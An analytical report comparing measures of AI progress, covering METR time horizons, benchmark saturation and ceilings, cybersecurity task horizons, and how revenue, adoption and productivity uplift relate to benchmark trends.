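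A missing measurement can look like a slowdown too. The September 2026 copy of METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon, and the most recent addition was Mythos Preview in May. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it can stand behind, and it says its limited capacity means readers shouldn't treat the chart as a complete record. The gap after May 2026 reflects the state of the task suite and METR's workload, and isn't evidence that progress paused.

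### Saturated tests inside an index

A composite index postpones the ceiling by combining tests of different difficulty. How well this works depends on how the index combines them.

When an index is a plain average of test scores, saturation slows it gradually. Suppose three sound tests have difficulties one unit of log-odds apart, and ability again rises by one unit a year, starting at the level of the easiest test. The average score goes from 30% to 50%, 70%, 85% and 94%. The first two gains are equal and look like steady progress, while the smaller gains after that look like a slowdown. Replacing the easiest test early enough restores the slope, but it causes a break in the series like those in the Artificial Analysis index.

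Epoch's index (ECI) handles saturation better because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope. On ARC-AGI, a model near the benchmark's difficulty of 145 gains about 5 percentage points per index point. At 165, where the frontier line stood in late August 2026, the gain is only a third of a percentage point. ARC-AGI scores therefore have almost no effect on where the index places the strongest models, and nobody needs to remove the benchmark by hand. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, a model at 165 still gains about 1.1 percentage points per index point.

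The estimate for a leading model then rests on fewer tests, mostly new or shallow ones. Its error range widens, and each new benchmark has more effect on the estimated frontier. The index does not flatten the way an average does, but its latest points become the most likely to change as more results come in.

Broken items can still cause a false slowdown here, because Epoch's standard curve runs to 100%. Suppose models at 165 on the index get stuck at 94% on a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, when the curve predicts 98%. The fit can place those models slightly lower or flatten the test's curve. If it only flattened the curve, the slope would fall from 0.21 to 0.14, and a rise from 20% to 80% on this test would count for 20 index points instead of 13. Progress would then look too fast in the middle of the scale and too slow at the top. Results on the other benchmarks limit this distortion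 if most of them are sound.

The same two parameters also give a rough estimate of how long a benchmark stays useful. A model needs about 21 more index points to go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI, and about 55 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, ARC-AGI is useful at the frontier for a year and a half and WeirdML for almost four. The frontier should have passed 90% on ARC-AGI around the end of 2025, and on the current trend it will do so on WeirdML in about March 2027. Because benchmarks are useful for such a short time, long trends are hard to study. Epoch AI said the limiting factor in its test of the 2024 speed-up was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of model releases.

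### Correcting for a ceiling

The simplest remedy is to report a lower bound. If a model solved all 43 problems on a test like Tier 4, its log-odds would be infinite, but we could still be 95% confident that its true success rate on such problems was at least 93%. METR did this when it reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview.

Lower bounds help only if the people fitting trends treat them as bounds. Suppose the frontier horizon is 12 hours in February and doubles every four months, reaching 48 hours in October. If a chart shows everything above 16 hours as exactly 16, the horizon appears to have grown by a third in eight months, a doubling time of 19 months instead of four. Leaving out the capped models avoids this error but discards the fact that they exceeded 16 hours. A better fit would require only that the line pass above 16 hours on the capped models' dates.

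Benchmark ceilings also make forecasts harder to check. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. She therefore gave nearly 80% probability to a horizon longer than the 16 hours METR could reliably measure with its task suite at the time.

Capping recorded task lengths reduces the influence of a few long, doubtful estimates, but it adds no information about how models perform on the longest tasks. METR found that an eight-hour cap would cut 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It estimated the correction for noisy task lengths at about 30% for frontier models and could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

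METR needs harder tasks to measure the most capable models. Most of the tasks it originally used to estimate time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, which made estimates at the upper end more precise. The top of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and was already near the new suite's limit.

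Doubling the length of the longest task lets METR measure only one more doubling of the horizon, which AI covers in three to four months at recent rates, and it doubles the cost of timing people. If METR wanted three successful human timings of a 160-hour task, and half of the attempts failed, as they did in its original study, it would need six attempts, or 960 hours of skilled work, for a single task. Expert estimates of task length are much cheaper but bring back the errors that make long horizons doubtful.

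METR released a suite with much longer tasks in November 2026, and the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues ends with the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Task length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, which is between METR's January rates for the trends since 2023 and since 2024. The harder tasks therefore show no slowdown, and the apparent gap after May was a gap in measurement.

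The new figure also allows a rough check on the old ones. GPT-6 Astra is about 11 ECI points ahead of Opus 4.6, which at 4 to 5 points per doubling makes its horizon 4.6 to 6.7 times as long. Astra's horizon would then be 55 to 81 hours based on METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 33 to 48 hours based on the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR got with private tasks only. The second range fits a 40-hour week much better. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, as several corrections had already suggested. It is also possible that Astra gained less in software than in its overall score, or that a working week on the new suite is harder than results on the old suite would suggest.

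Nguyen and Fithian warned that this last possibility is a general risk when a suite grows. They suggest plotting the chance of success on tasks of several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the models' release dates. Unlike a single horizon, the chart would show which lengths the best models have mastered and whether neighbouring lengths, such as 4 and 15 minutes, differ in difficulty at all.

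Dropping saturated tests keeps an average useful for choosing between current models. In a fitted index, it is better to stop paying to run new models on a saturated test but keep its past scores, because they link the models of 2023 to those of 2026. The new test also has to be introduced early enough for several models to be run on both tests.

New tests can have the opposite problem, a floor. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design their own AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If every model scores zero, the test cannot measure improvement, and the first success will look like a sudden jump even if ability has been rising steadily. Giving partial credit would show some of that progress earlier.

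## How rates of progress differ between kinds of task

Harder tasks keep a suite useful, but they don't show whether its trend holds for other kinds of work. A model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes, can differ between kinds of work, and so can the rate at which that horizon grows. Horizons differ widely. In METR's *Time Horizon Limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Growth rates look more alike, and most estimates fall between two and eight months per doubling. But these estimates depend on assumptions about how long tasks take people and how quickly success falls with task length, and those assumptions can change a rate severalfold.

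### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published scores to estimate time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. METR worked out how long the tasks take people, then fitted nearly the same kind of curve as for its own suite. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR often had to improvise its estimates of task length.

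| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH (contest problems) | Kwa's own attempts at 28 problems, 24 of them correct |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Kwa's rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard |
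| Mock AIME (a school mathematics contest) | The exam's 180 minutes, divided unequally among 15 questions |
| OSWorld (using a computer by sight) | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Distance between human interventions, at assumed speeds |

METR lengthened the times of tasks that people often fail, where it knew or could guess how often they succeed. It assumed that the last AIME question takes about 24 minutes and that only one contestant in ten solves it, so the question counts as about four hours. With this adjustment, the hardest question takes nearly 50 times as long as the easiest, instead of 5 times. A model that progresses from the easy questions to the hard ones therefore passes through 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. METR reported a doubling time of about three months for Mock AIME, which would have been roughly seven months without the adjustment.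 It did not adjust the times in its own suite, because people often failed those tasks for reasons that don't apply to models.

METR also corrected for guessing by starting its curve at the chance score instead of zero. On questions with four options, the horizon is the task length at which the model scores 62.5%, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

Some benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope of its own suite (0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 in the units of the earlier sections). This assumption has little effect on the estimated horizon when a model scores near 50%, but it can cause large errors at scores far from 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes ten minutes and a model scores 90%. Its horizon is about two hours with the assumed slope, but 43 minutes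 if the true slope is 1.5 in the latter units, and six and a half hours if it is 0.6. LiveCodeBench has a much steeper slope than METR's suite, and METR overestimated the growth in horizons when it applied the average slope there.

Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time on its own suite in 2024 was about four months, within that range, but its average since 2019 was about seven months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate clicking may explain part of the gap, since it was involved in more than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's developers sampled.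 The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

Many of these horizons are longer than the longest task in their benchmark. The longest LiveCodeBench problem takes 80 minutes by Kwa's rule of thumb, for example, so any longer horizon on that benchmark is an extrapolation. METR called each result noisy and put more weight on the overall pattern.

The method did not work on video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR concluded that video length barely predicts difficulty and left such benchmarks out of its main analysis. It excluded any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

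### Three estimates for cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length at which models succeed 80% of the time, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 each year, and the second by 5.9.

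Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up, partly because its suite had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI uses the token limit to hold scores down, because without it models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

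The improvement was probably real, though its size is uncertain. AISI also tests models on simulated attacks on small corporate networks, but doesn't use the results to estimate time horizons. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

Other researchers found similar rates of progress in cybersecurity but very different time horizons. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls his June 2025 estimate of a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by the firm Lyptus Research with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and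 GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026.

Going from six minutes to three hours in eight months would take nearly five doublings, or one every 1.6 months. Neither study found doublings that fast. At Peters' rate, six minutes would have grown to about 18, so the remaining tenfold gap probably comes from differences in method. For example, Peters gave models only one attempt at each task. This suggests that a change of method affects estimates of the rate much less than estimates of the level.

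### Why office work appears to progress fastest

The study covering the widest range of work found the shortest doubling time in this section. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from an official US list of the work done in different occupations, such as managers, nurses and salespeople. They kept only tasks that a model could help with in writing. Experienced workers gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

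The length of task that the best models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's fastest rate. But success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025, which means the odds of success grew about 1.4-fold a year. That equals a gain of about 60 Elo points a year against the tasks, close to the 65 points a year that the best models have gained on Arena's text leaderboard. The two scales differ, but both depend on people's opinions of short written answers.

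Both results are correct, because success hardly depends on task length in these data. A tenfold longer task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data, they found a drop of 1.08, four times as large. (These slopes pool all the models, so they are not comparable with the slopes of individual models given earlier.) When the curve is this flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 60%. With the steeper slope from METR's data, the same improvement in the odds would double the horizon about every 11 months.

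The estimated task lengths show the problem even more clearly. The line fitted to all 41 models crosses a 50% success rate at about 100 hours of human work and 80% at about three seconds. Neither figure usefully describes what a model can do. METR's July 2025 rule would have excluded these data, because doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.08.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates. On that measure, failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time falls to 1.6 months, but failures take longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years. The paper describes progress as faster at this higher standard, which is true only of the doubling time.

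It is less clear why the curve is so flat. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the reported task times would have to be typically off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's result, which they thought implausible. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve (0.99). Their preferred explanation is that right answers are less definite in ordinary work than in METR's tasks.

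The results by occupation suggest that the format of the tasks matters at least as much as the kind of work. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure, although METR's software tasks give a steep slope. In the survey, each task had to fit into a prompt of about 150 words and each answer into 700. A description that short may leave out much of what makes a 20-hour job take 20 hours. In 11 of the 22 job families, including legal and healthcare work, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Longer tasks in those families were not measurably harder for models, so a doubling time has no clear meaning.

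### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

Horizon lengths also vary widely within software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. The author had previously expected a factor of four and now considers more than 100 plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The full range is therefore 40- to 60-fold, or about two years of progress at a doubling every 131 days. These figures are one researcher's judgments, based on demonstrations and personal experiments, not measured horizons.

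MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which models have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, gives some support. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one program in 14 hours for $251, and the benchmark's developers believe a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. That is 80 to 680 working hours, or roughly 4 to 50 times the model's horizon on METR's suite, which index-based estimates put at 14 to 19 hours. However, one success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, and Epoch AI warns that models have probably seen some of the original programs in training.

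Redwood Research's explanation is that automatic checking helps a model both in training and while it works. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers can run enormous numbers of attempts cheaply if a program can score them, but training is slower, more expensive and noisier if a person has to judge each one. While working, a model that can check its own results can write tests, see what fails and keep making repairs, so a single mistake seldom ruins the project. Redwood Research thinks this second advantage is larger, because the gap between tasks that a model can check for itself and tasks that only its trainers can check is bigger than the gap between tasks that only its trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

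A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought that AIs succeed at the very longest tasks less because the work is easy to check than because it is easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a program with a clear specification is usually easy both to test and to divide.

A cleaner test keeps the tasks the same and changes only how the work is judged. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Maintainers sometimes reject good work, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had previously been accepted, so METR scaled the results by that rate. The models' success rate was still 24 percentage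 points lower under maintainer review than under automated tests.

The evidence on the rate of progress was much weaker. Success as judged by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but with a standard error of 5.5, and the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when METR included only record-setting models. Unlike human developers, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

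The MirrorCode results support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best solve rate of 56% in June, and Clark quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. If those figures are comparable, the odds of success tripled in a year. On METR's suite, a doubling of the time horizon every 131 days corresponds to about a fivefold rise in the odds over a year. So the best evidence that checkability matters concerns how well models perform, and it is still unclear whether they also improve faster on easily checked tasks.

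Redwood Research thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at long tasks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* offers a small counterexample, though it covers only one task, which isn't enough to establish a rate. It tested 12 models spanning three years on reproducing the same piece of research, and found a predictable trend that was visible years before the ability seemed to appear.

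Most occupations offer much less scope for this kind of training than software does. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how suitable 17,893 occupational tasks are for reinforcement learning. Of these, 43.9% score zero because they need physical work, and the rest average 52. These ratings indicate where training would be feasible, not how well it has worked.

### How the mix of tasks sets the rate

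Suppose a suite contains two kinds of task, and the best model starts with a one-hour horizon on both. Its horizon doubles every three months on the kind that is easy to check and every 12 months on the other. After two years, the horizons are 256 hours and 4 hours. The table shows the single horizon for the whole suite if each kind of task has a slope of 0.85.

| Share of easily checked tasks | Horizon after two years | Doubling time |
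|---|---|---|
| 100% | 256 hours | 3 months |
| 60% | 60 hours | 4.1 months |
| 50% | 32 hours | 4.8 months |
| 40% | 17 hours | 5.9 months |
| 0% | 4 hours | 12 months |

With equal shares of the two kinds of task, the combined horizon is the geometric mean of the two horizons, because at 32 hours the model's success rate on one kind is as far above 50% as its rate on the other is below. The model passes about 85% of the easily checked tasks of that length and about 15% of the others, so its horizon is not 32 hours on either kind. Raising the share of easily checked tasks from 40% to 60% shortens the doubling time by almost a third, even with the same models. If the designers made that change during the two years, it would also add 1.8 doublings that did not come from better models.

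Real suites overrepresent easily checked tasks because designers need tasks that a computer can score. Kwa points out that any such task can also serve as training material, so it is hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overstate performance on real work. If this bias stays constant and AI improves at the same pace on all kinds of work, the benchmark overstates the level of performance but not the rate of progress. If AI improves faster on easily checked tasks, the published rate is too high for other work, and the gap between performance on the benchmark and on other work widens every year.

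## Revenue, usage and productivity compared with benchmark progress

Paying customers judge AI on whatever work they give it, so revenue, usage and productivity figures should capture some of what benchmarks miss. But these figures differ from one another even more than the capability measures do. Anthropic's revenue has recently doubled about every three months, while the share of US firms using AI would take more than two years to double at its current pace.

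### Revenue, users and adoption as growth rates

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue (often one month's) scaled up to a year. OpenAI's chief financial officer gave run rates of $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put it above $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. These last two reports probably counted different things, because otherwise revenue grew by three-quarters in under seven weeks, a rate of 77-fold a year.

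Anthropic said in September 2025 that its revenue run rate had risen from about $1 billion at the start of the year to over $5 billion in August. The latest figure, more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026, comes from one unnamed source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

OpenAI announced 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The US Census Bureau has the best data series on AI use by ordinary firms. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

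| Series | Change | Basis | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic run rate | $1bn to $65bn in 19 months | Company, then unnamed source | 14 | 3 months |
| OpenAI run rate, 2025 | $6bn to $20bn in 12 months | Company | 3.3 | 7 months |
| OpenAI run rate, to August 2026 | $20bn to $40bn in 7½ months | Company, then press report | 3 | 7½ months |
| OpenAI run rate, to September 2026 | $20bn to $70bn in 9 months | Company, then unnamed sources | 5.3 | 5 months |
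| ChatGPT weekly users | 300m to 800m in 10 months | Company | 3.2 | 7 months |
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in 8 months | Official survey | 1.35 | 28 months |

METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that, and OpenAI's has probably grown more slowly. Adoption has grown slowly partly because a share of firms can't pass 100%. But even the odds that a firm uses AI, the same kind of measure used for benchmark accuracy, double only every 22 months, far slower than anything else in the table. The survey also counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that hands its programming to AI agents, so revenue can multiply while adoption barely changes.

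OpenAI's growth in 2025 came mostly from reaching more people. Its revenue rose 3.3-fold while ChatGPT's weekly users rose 2.7-fold, so revenue per user rose by only about a quarter. At that rate, ChatGPT would soon run out of new users, because its 800 million weekly users are already about a tenth of the world's population, which leaves room for little more than three doublings.

Use per person can grow much faster. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the working time of agents at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the rise to between May and October, which implies a doubling about every six weeks. This measures input, though, so an agent that works all night and fails counts as much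 as one that succeeds.

### Revenue per index point

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses an exponential curve to relate the leading AI developer's revenue to ECI. It finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points, or doubled every 4.5 points. The time horizon doubles at almost the same rate, once every 4 to 5 points.

The match looks like a coincidence, because the rate varies widely between companies. Between the end of 2024 and the end of July 2026, the ECI record rose by about 20 points, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Fable 5. Over that period, Anthropic's revenue rose 65-fold, or tenfold per 11 points, and OpenAI's rose almost sevenfold, or tenfold per 24 points. The revenue of whichever company was ahead rose elevenfold, or tenfold per 20 points or so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites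 an Epoch AI estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year, with Anthropic as a notable outlier. That would be tenfold per 29 points.

Revenue can rise for reasons other than better models. The AI Futures Project lists other factors, including the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers and the profit margin on that service, and it expects revenue growth to slow. Customers also move between rivals, and products change. A programming agent that runs for hours uses far more paid computation than a chat, even if both use the same model.

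The first quarter of 2026 shows how large these other influences can be. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times, when the company had planned capacity for 10 times a year, according to Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026). At that rate, both roughly tripled in three months. The fitted curve gives growth of 1.7 times for a quarter's typical ECI rise of about 3.5 points.

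### Uplift in trials, surveys and code repositories

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a firm's work. An uplift of 2 means the same work takes half the time, and an uplift below 1 means AI slows the work down.

The most careful measurements come from METR's randomised trials. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

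Starting in late 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Returning developers finished about 18% faster with AI (an uplift of 1.2) and new recruits about 4% faster (1.04), but neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thought both figures were too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

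Suppose that AI triples the speed of three tasks in ten and does nothing for the rest. The true uplift is 1.25x. If developers keep half of the sped-up tasks out of the experiment, the measured uplift is 1.13x, and if they keep all of them out, it is 1x. The bias grows as the tools improve, because developers have more reason to refuse to work without them.

Even allowing for that, the returning developers' uplift rose only modestly, about 1.45-fold, while the best models' time horizons grew from about one hour to five between the start and end of 2025.

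Survey estimates are higher. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported uplift of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times among Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's survey seven months earlier had found 1.25 times for coding. The growth rate between the two Anthropic surveys depends on the measure used. Uplift doubled about every four months, but the gain over working without AI (uplift minus one) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months.

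Staff at an AI company have reasons to think well of its product, so they may overestimate how much it helps them. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the actual factor was 0.84, so they overestimated by half. The same error would reduce Anthropic's figure of 4 to 2.7. A constant error would not affect the growth rate, but staff may well have become more enthusiastic as the tools improved, which would exaggerate the growth.

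Activity counts are less subjective but easier to misread. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A study by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review, was 2.09 times its baseline.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Only the increase in coding activity resembles the growth on a capability chart.

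Cunningham and colleagues combine reported uplift with ECI and estimate that research productivity at AI companies has risen by about 9% per index point since coding agents appeared. Revenue rises by about 17% per point on the AI Futures curve. Because the 9% estimate is based on reported uplift, the surveys' bias affects it too.

### The 15-minute horizon inside OpenAI

Much of this disagreement would disappear if researchers could measure time horizons on real work. OpenAI's data on its own staff come closest to such a measurement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used them to estimate that from January to July 2026, OpenAI's models had an 80% success rate on research tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and that July's result was close to the period's average. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86%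 of the time.

The five-point rule had suggested 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. In November Naam estimated the 80% horizon on real tasks at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and tool errors. These horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark-based estimates.

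Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Naam accepts that the comparison is not like for like, but thinks the gap is too large for this to explain it.

The claim that the horizon stood still is harder to square with OpenAI's own account, in which success rates generally increased over the same months at several task lengths. Both can be true if the gains came mainly on long tasks. OpenAI's later figures, for March to October, allow a rough check. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the success rates for two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks gives these horizons:

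| | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The 80% figures are approximate because they are extrapolated to task lengths far below those in the data, but the October value is close to Naam's. As with Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, the success curve became flatter, so the same data show rapid progress at 50% and near stagnation at 80%.

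Neither reading controls for which tasks researchers chose to give agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the gain. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by type of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of their tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the models. If researchers instead gave better agents harder work, the success rate could understate the improvement.

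Human help also makes the comparison harder. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. According to Naam, Anthropic's chart of its own research similarly shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

### Why output rises more slowly than capability

Adoption takes time. If time horizons double every four months, a firm that needs two years to adopt a tool is working with models six doublings behind the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to add only 1.4% to productivity over the next three. Use is uneven even among people with the best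 access. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures fit a simple model in which AI speeds up coding but people still design, test and review the software. If writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times faster, releases rise by 30%. Infinitely fast coding would raise them by 56%, because the other 64% of the effort would remain. Developers can exceed that limit only by speeding up the other work too.

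An agent saves time on average only if its success rate is above a threshold. If a task takes a person an hour, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo the task whenever the agent fails, the agent must succeed more than half the time.

| Agent's success rate | Person's time per task | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 minutes | 0.83 |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 1.00 |
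| 80% | 42 minutes | 1.43 |
| 95% | 33 minutes | 1.82 |
| 99% | 31 minutes | 1.96 |

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time makes its user slower, which is one possible cause of a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial. When the success rate rises from 95% to 99%, the odds of success rise about fivefold, but uplift barely changes because checking already takes up nearly all the user's time. Steady progress in log-odds can therefore produce a loss in productivity, then a quick gain, then a plateau. The next big gain comes when the user trusts the agent enough to stop checking every attempt. Researchers at OpenAI still often have to supervise agents closely, because work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

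Revenue can grow more slowly than use because prices fall. If the price of a given service halves and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by only half. Competition can also keep revenue flat while models improve rapidly, if rivals match each new model and undercut its price.

These obstacles also apply to AI research itself. Agent use per researcher at OpenAI rose 11-fold in five months, yet its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of ECI, compared with Epoch's general figure of 14. Public record-setting models from GPT-5 onwards have improved at about the same pace, so there is little sign so far that the extra agents have pulled OpenAI's models ahead of the trend. More computing power could also explain some of the difference between 16.4 and 14. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since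 January 2025, but the company's computing power also grew considerably over that period.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR guessed about 80%. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas stress instead that each unit of progress costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*.

### The case for measuring AI in money

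The argument for economic measures is that people already know why they matter. Most people understand why a doubling of unemployment would be serious, but it is hard to say what 300 points on ECI would mean for anyone. Money is also measured on a ratio scale with no ceiling at 100%, and test designers don't choose what counts towards it. Customers pay for the whole job, including the judgment and reliability that automatic scoring tends to miss. If AI is about to transform the world, the change should reach output and employment at some point, so the executives' reports of no effect are evidence, at least about the present.

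The price buyers will pay for an upgrade reflects its value to them, which may have little to do with how much the model has improved. A slight gain in reliability that lets companies stop checking invoices could be worth billions, while a huge gain in pure mathematics might bring in almost no revenue. Revenue also misses capabilities that developers hold back. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities.

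Sales also measure only part of the value. Cunningham and colleagues cite choice experiments that ask people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and in these the benefit to users substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% with agents must do at least as much as the full team without them, an uplift of at least 1.67. That is in the middle of METR's survey range, though it is based on opinions about a hypothetical trade.

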